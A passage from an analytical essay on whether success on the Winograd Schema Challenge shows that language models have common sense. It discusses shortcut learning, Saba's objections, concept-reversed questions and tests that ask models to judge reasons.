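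Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote both the 2012 paper and the history, and in the history they gave up the first premise. They and their colleagues now say it was a mistake to assume that choosing a pronoun's referent requires commonsense knowledge and the ability to reason with it. More generally, they say it is a mistake to suppose that if people do a task in a certain way, machines must do it the same way.

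The shortcut tests support this retreat, since some questions can be answered by word association. But the history also argues that systems have passed the test while lacking common sense, and that claim requires evidence from outside the test. Kocijan and colleagues offer some, including nonsensical answers from large language models and GPT-3's failure on an example from 1972. This evidence concerns GPT-3 and other systems of its time. A newer model that passes the Winograd test and also does well on such examples would not be a case of passing without common sense. The history therefore gives good reason to deny that a high score proves common sense, but it can't show that every high-scoring model lacks it.

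### Browning and LeCun on linguistic competence

Browning and LeCun (2023), in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain the mistake differently. They argue that the test looked like a good measure of common sense only because of a particular view of how understanding language relates to knowing about the world. They associate this view with symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as explicit statements and give the program procedures for reasoning with them. On this view, the words of the councilmen sentence don't determine who feared violence, so a program has to consult a separate set of facts about councils and demonstrations.

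Browning and LeCun say that most researchers who work on large language models reject that picture. The two argue that without it, picking the right referent seems to test only skill with language. They add that we are unlikely to learn much about common sense or genuine intelligence from any linguistic test.

Some facts about pronouns fit this view. The linguist Andrew Kehler put the councilmen sentence into the passive, so that the demonstrators "were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". Readers generally take this "they" to mean the demonstrators, although nothing about councils or demonstrators has changed. In another of his examples, Margaret Thatcher admires Hillary Clinton, and George W. Bush worships "her". Readers take "her" to mean Clinton, though when Kehler devised the sentence Bush was much more likely to worship Thatcher. People evidently rely on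 the form of a sentence as well as on what they know, and they sometimes follow the form even when their knowledge favors a different reading.

The twin sentences in a Winograd schema have the same form but different answers, so a reader can't find the answer from form alone. The reader must also know something about fearing and advocating violence. It is hard to say whether this is knowledge of the two verbs or knowledge of what makes officials refuse permits, and Browning and LeCun's conclusion depends on a useful distinction between these two kinds of knowledge.

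Their conclusion also weakens some criticisms of language models. If linguistic tests reveal little about common sense, a poor result on one is weak evidence that a model lacks it. The accuracy of Trinh and Le's ensemble was near chance after Trichelair and colleagues switched the candidates. That result would show a weakness in handling sentences, but not necessarily a lack of common sense.

### 63.7% and "close to 100%"

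The second premise is false for Trinh and Le's models. The founders required near-human success, which they presumably took to be close to 100%, but the ensemble scored 63.7%.

A simple model shows how large the gap is. Suppose a program knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. It gets all of the first group right and half of the second:

Accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

k = 2 × accuracy − 1

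For 63.7%, k is about 27%, so the ensemble's score is what we would expect from a program that could answer 75 of the 273 questions and guessed at random on the other 198. The same formula gives 84% for Bender's human participants, who averaged 92%, and 77% for GPT-3. The formula assumes that every answer is either reliable or random, which isn't true of real models. If misleading associations made the ensemble do worse than chance on some questions, it must have had a sound basis for answering more than 75 of the others. But the 75 include questions that a model can answer by association alone.

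Still, the founders saw value in some scores below the pass mark. In 2012 they claimed that a program had to work out what was going on in the sentence even to do better than guessing. The 2022 history describes their original thinking similarly, saying that a program with an accuracy statistically above 50% "is accomplishing something significant by way of understanding". By that standard, which most researchers accepted when Trinh and Le wrote, 63.7% was evidence of some understanding. But the standard depends on the first premise, because association can also raise a score above 50%.

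The second premise is true of the best later models, at least for questions in their original wording. The most accurate model in Vendrow and colleagues' 2025 check made three errors on 195 questions. Although every model that Gevers and colleagues tested did worse on reworded questions, the argument for a current model with a near-perfect score depends mostly on the other two premises.

### What the questions leave out

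The third premise is easiest to check against a list of what the questions require. Zhang, Zhao and Song (2020), in *WinoWhy*, made one by asking people to explain the answer to every question in WSC-273. Five online workers gave reasons for each question, which produced 1,365 reasons, and other workers judged 992 of them valid. A further group sorted the valid reasons by the kind of knowledge they used. A question could belong to more than one kind:

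| Kind of knowledge | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Events and states | waking up comes before opening one's eyes | 88 |
| Objects | cats have ears | 82 |
| Space | something at the back can be hidden from view | 64 |
| Properties | ice is cold | 32 |
| Quantity | 2 is smaller than 10 | 20 |
| Other | | 48 |

This is a fair spread for 273 short questions, but the categories are so general that a test could cover them all and still miss whole areas of life. Kocijan and colleagues list some gaps in the Winograd collection. Only one schema concerns what a person knows about someone else's beliefs, and none deals with ethical questions, such as how to share scarce resources. The questions hardly cover farming or crafts such as knitting, where people learn how a stiff object behaves against a flexible one. Some questions also assume a particular society. For example, Charlie's ingratitude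 to the man who paid for his college education makes less sense where college is nearly free.

The twin format excludes some subjects. In a passage from the children's book *All-of-a-Kind Family*, a mother sits beside her daughter Sarah, strokes her hair and lets her weep. Understanding who is stroking whose hair takes some knowledge of how parents comfort children. But it is hard to think of a nearly identical sentence in which Sarah does the stroking, so the passage can't easily become a schema.

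A wider range of schemas would still test only one use of the knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues point out that if an object doesn't fit into a container, it won't fit into a smaller one either, whether it is a trophy in a suitcase, a picture on a page or milk in a bottle. People use this fact to follow a story or pack a car. A model might use it only to choose between "the trophy" and "the suitcase". This concern is greatest for models with further training on pronoun questions. In MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*, Yejin Choi, who led the work on WinoGrande, similarly called high Winograd scores "a data-set-specific achievement, not a general-task achievement".

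Kocijan and colleagues think it possible, and perhaps likely, that a language model that solves the existing schemas would also solve schemas about areas they don't cover, such as knitting or farming. But they argue that the score can't establish this.

### A good grasp or certain knowledge

Trinh and Le, who did not set out the three premises themselves, started from the idea that text encodes human knowledge, so a program that learns to predict text should pick up some of that knowledge. Earlier work gave them some reason to expect this, because word vectors learned from text could complete analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". Winograd questions need more context than single words, so Trinh and Le turned to language models, which beat chance without labelled answers and often seemed to rely on the special word. For example, when "big" was changed to "small" in the trophy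 question, the answer changed as it should.

They concluded from this that the models had "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". In a follow-up paper they claimed only that language models can capture "certain" commonsense knowledge.

The weaker claim needs much less support. A model that knows that heavy things are hard to lift has some commonsense knowledge, even if it knows nothing about knitting, so the third premise isn't needed. The claim also doesn't require near-perfect accuracy, only a score above chance on questions that obvious associations can't answer. The ensemble's 60.6% on the non-associative questions meets that condition. The claim still needs some version of the first premise, namely that knowledge is a better explanation of those right answers than associations too faint or complex for Trichelair and colleagues' annotators to notice.

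### Saba's three objections

In his 2018 commentary, Saba, then at Astound.ai, argued that Trinh and Le's approach could not work even in principle. He gave its accuracy as 70%, which is the result on PDP-60, but his objections don't depend on that figure.

Saba's first objection is that whatever a model learns about a trophy and a suitcase applies only to those words in that kind of sentence. The model has no hierarchy of types in which trophies, balls and laptops are all physical objects, he argued, so it has to start again when the trophy becomes a ball or a laptop and the suitcase becomes a bag. Saba put the number of combinations at more than 40 million. He also anticipated the reply that similar words have similar vectors. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, "winner" is close to "trophy", but nobody would expect a sentence about a winner in a suitcase to be as probable as one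 about a trophy.

This objection to the method underestimates what a neural network does. A language model uses the same parameters to process every sentence rather than storing a separate lesson for each, and it starts with a word's vector and then takes the surrounding words into account. Trinh and Le's models had seen few if any of the WSC-273 sentences in training, so learning only about particular sentences would have helped them little on the test. Much stronger evidence came in 2025, when models including GPT-5 did only slightly worse on Ojastu and colleagues' Estonian questions than on the English ones, although every word had changed.

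A weaker version of the objection held up for longer, because changing the people or objects in a question could still mislead a good model in 2024. *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the candidate answers with others chosen so that common associations would suggest the wrong one. For example, a man who couldn't lift his son because he was too weak became a bodybuilder who couldn't lift a frail senior. "He" is still the person trying to lift, but weakness now suggests the senior. The researchers wrote about a hundred such questions by hand and used language models to generate several hundred more, which experts checked.

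These are GPT-4's results, using a version from April 2024. "One example" means that the model saw a sample question with its answer first.

| Questions | Single questions, no example | Pair score, no example | Single questions, one example | Pair score, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd questions | 85.9% | 80.9% | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| Changed by hand | 53.9% | 37.3% | 76.5% | 68.6% |
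| Changed by a model | 54.6% | 28.3% | 74.6% | 60.9% |

Without an example, GPT-4 was close to chance on the changed questions. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because Han and colleagues looked for replacements that made a smaller model, Flan-T5, answer wrongly, and because the first row covers the whole Winograd set, including questions they could not make harder in this way. Human readers might also hesitate over a question in which a bodybuilder is too weak to lift a frail old person.

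A single example recovered more than half of the loss on the questions changed by hand, which suggests that GPT-4 had the relevant knowledge and did not always use it. Han and colleagues also prompted models to restate the question in general terms before answering it, with "PersonX" and "PersonY" in place of the bodybuilder and the senior. On the questions changed by hand, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, from 64.7% with one ordinary example to 78.4%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 62.7% to 70.6%. These gains also suggest that the models had knowledge they did not always use, because models that had learned only about particular nouns would gain nothing from having the nouns removed.

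Saba's second objection, which he considered more serious, was that changing small grammatical words, such as "because" to "although", would barely affect a model's probabilities. This too is an objection to the method, since the test already includes such cases. In one of the founders' schemas, Pete envies Martin "because" or "although" he is very successful. In another, Ann asked Mary when the library closes, "but" or "because" she had forgotten.

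Zhou and colleagues' experiments with conjunctions had already provided evidence against the claim by 2019, and the 2025 scores largely refute it as a claim about language models in general. A model that ignored grammatical words would get one twin wrong in every schema whose twins differ only in such a word, but the best model in the 2025 check made only three errors in total. Weaker models still had trouble with some of these words, as in the question about the newspaper and the backpack, where changing "over" to "in" reverses the answer.

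Of his objections, Saba thought the third was fatal to any method that learns from data. It concerns things a text never names, such as the guitar in his sentence about Dave. He treats these omissions as one case of what he calls "missing text" in a longer paper, meaning what writers leave out because they assume readers know it. He argues there that Winograd schemas are a special case of missing text.

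The objection applies equally to Trinh and Le's procedure, which needs somebody to supply the candidates, and to the test, which always supplies them. Kocijan and colleagues count this among the test's limitations. Ordinary speech is full of pronouns that refer to people or things the speaker never mentions, such as "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home". Models that write their answers in words can name something absent from the text, so the restriction no longer applies to language models as such. Winograd scores, including the near-perfect ones of 2025, don't measure how well models do this.

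### Asking for reasons

In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that programs should have to explain their answers, so that they couldn't pass without commonsense reasoning. The organisers decided against it because they saw no clear way to grade explanations. Kocijan and colleagues think this decision may have hastened the test's defeat. They add that if the organisers had required explanations, they would probably now be writing about the difficulty of grading them.

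Later researchers avoided the grading problem by giving models ready-made reasons to judge. For the WinoWhy test, Zhang and colleagues combined reasons people gave for the right answer, reasons people gave for the other twin, and reasons GPT-2 wrote. In one question, the fish ate the worm and "it" was hungry. A good reason for choosing the fish is that hungry creatures tend to eat. In the twin, "it" was tasty, and the reason for choosing the worm is that the worm is the one being eaten. GPT-2's reason was that "worm" is a common name for a variety of fish.

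Workers marked 1,270 of the reasons as good and 1,595 as bad, so a program that rejected every reason would be right 55.7% of the time. The best model not trained to judge reasons was RoBERTa with further training on WinoGrande. It answered 87.6% of WSC-273 correctly but judged only 58.2% of the reasons correctly. After training on some of the reasons, the best model, a version of BERT, reached 77.8% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models could answer the questions without fully understanding the reasons for the answers.

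The conclusion may be right, but the method put the models at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues joined each question to a reason, computed the probability of the combined text, and accepted the reason if that probability was above a fixed threshold. A good reason made of rare words can fall below the threshold while a bad one made of common words passes. Full scoring has the same problem with rare nouns, but this method also lacks a second candidate for comparison.

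Some of the labels are also wrong. He, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *WINOLOGIC*, found that workers had accepted "the brown suitcase is too large" as a reason why the trophy is the thing that is too large. They had also accepted "it is a game". He and colleagues built their own test by writing the necessary knowledge in formal logic first. For the man who was too weak to lift his son, they used this rule:

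x can lift y if and only if x is strong

In the sentence, the father could not lift the son, so by the rule the father is not strong. "He", the weak one, is therefore the father. The researchers used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions, to confirm that each rule supported the right answer. They then put the rules into English and wrote a false partner for each. One false rule is that if X is far too strong, X could not lift Y.

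The dataset began with 562 sentences, half of them true. Six students agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time on average, and He and colleagues kept the 518 sentences on which at least five of the six agreed. None of the models they tested, which included GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, got more than 58% right.

Here too the low scores have more than one explanation. In the main version of the test, the model compared two statements, one saying that "he" is the man because of the rule, the other saying that "he" is the son because of the same rule. Preferring the first counted as accepting the rule. A model that always preferred the right candidate, whatever reason followed, would accept every rule, true or false, and score about 48%. Instead, the models on average preferred the right candidate about half the time, whether the rule was true or false. RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande did little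 better, although it gets almost nine in ten Winograd questions right in the usual format. The unusual wording evidently kept it from giving answers it could give in that format, so its failure to judge the rules is weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge they describe.

The published scores on both tests are for models from 2018 and 2019, so we can learn little from them about models that can write out their reasoning. In 2024, Han and colleagues added one of WinoWhy's reasons to the example question that a model saw before answering. On the questions changed by hand, this raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 64.7% to 77.5% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 62.7% to 52.0%. The models in the 2025 check could reason in writing before they chose, but the check scored only their final choices. A score of 98.5% therefore doesn't show that the reasoning behind each answer was sound.

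### Whether text can teach common sense

One objection would apply even to a model that gave perfect answers and good reasons. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021) argues that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that a machine exposed only to language can't gain that understanding. Its example is a sentence in which a sports car passes a mail truck because "it" was going slower. To understand the sentence, a reader has to know that vehicles are objects that move through space and that people with their own purposes drive them. Writers rarely state such things. The essay cites cognitive scientists who think that people are born with basic knowledge of space and time and build on it to learn language, and it suggests that machines need the same basic knowledge.

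The reply is that where knowledge comes from is a separate question from what it consists of. Most people who know that emergency rooms treat stab wounds read or heard about it and never saw it happen, but it is still common sense. The challenge's founders accepted that statistical methods might "gather commonsense knowledge" from large collections of text. Text can also contain indirect evidence of facts that writers rarely state, such as the many sentences about people who couldn't lift something heavy.

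The reply shows only that text could be enough for some common sense. The founders mentioned two things a program might learn from text, commonsense knowledge and patterns of pronoun use, and either could lead to a right answer on a Winograd question. The difference should show when the program needs the same fact for another task. A program that has learned how containers work should be able to say what will happen to a quart of milk poured into a pint bottle, as well as what "it" refers to in the sentence about the trophy. Kocijan and colleagues therefore recommend tests with less rigid scoring, in which a program answers open questions about a long document, carries out a new task from spoken or written instructions, or responds to an examiner who keeps probing. They suggest that the examiner ask about concrete things, such as a pot that someone knocks off a counter, because in their experience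 AI systems make mistakes about those more often than about abstract topics.
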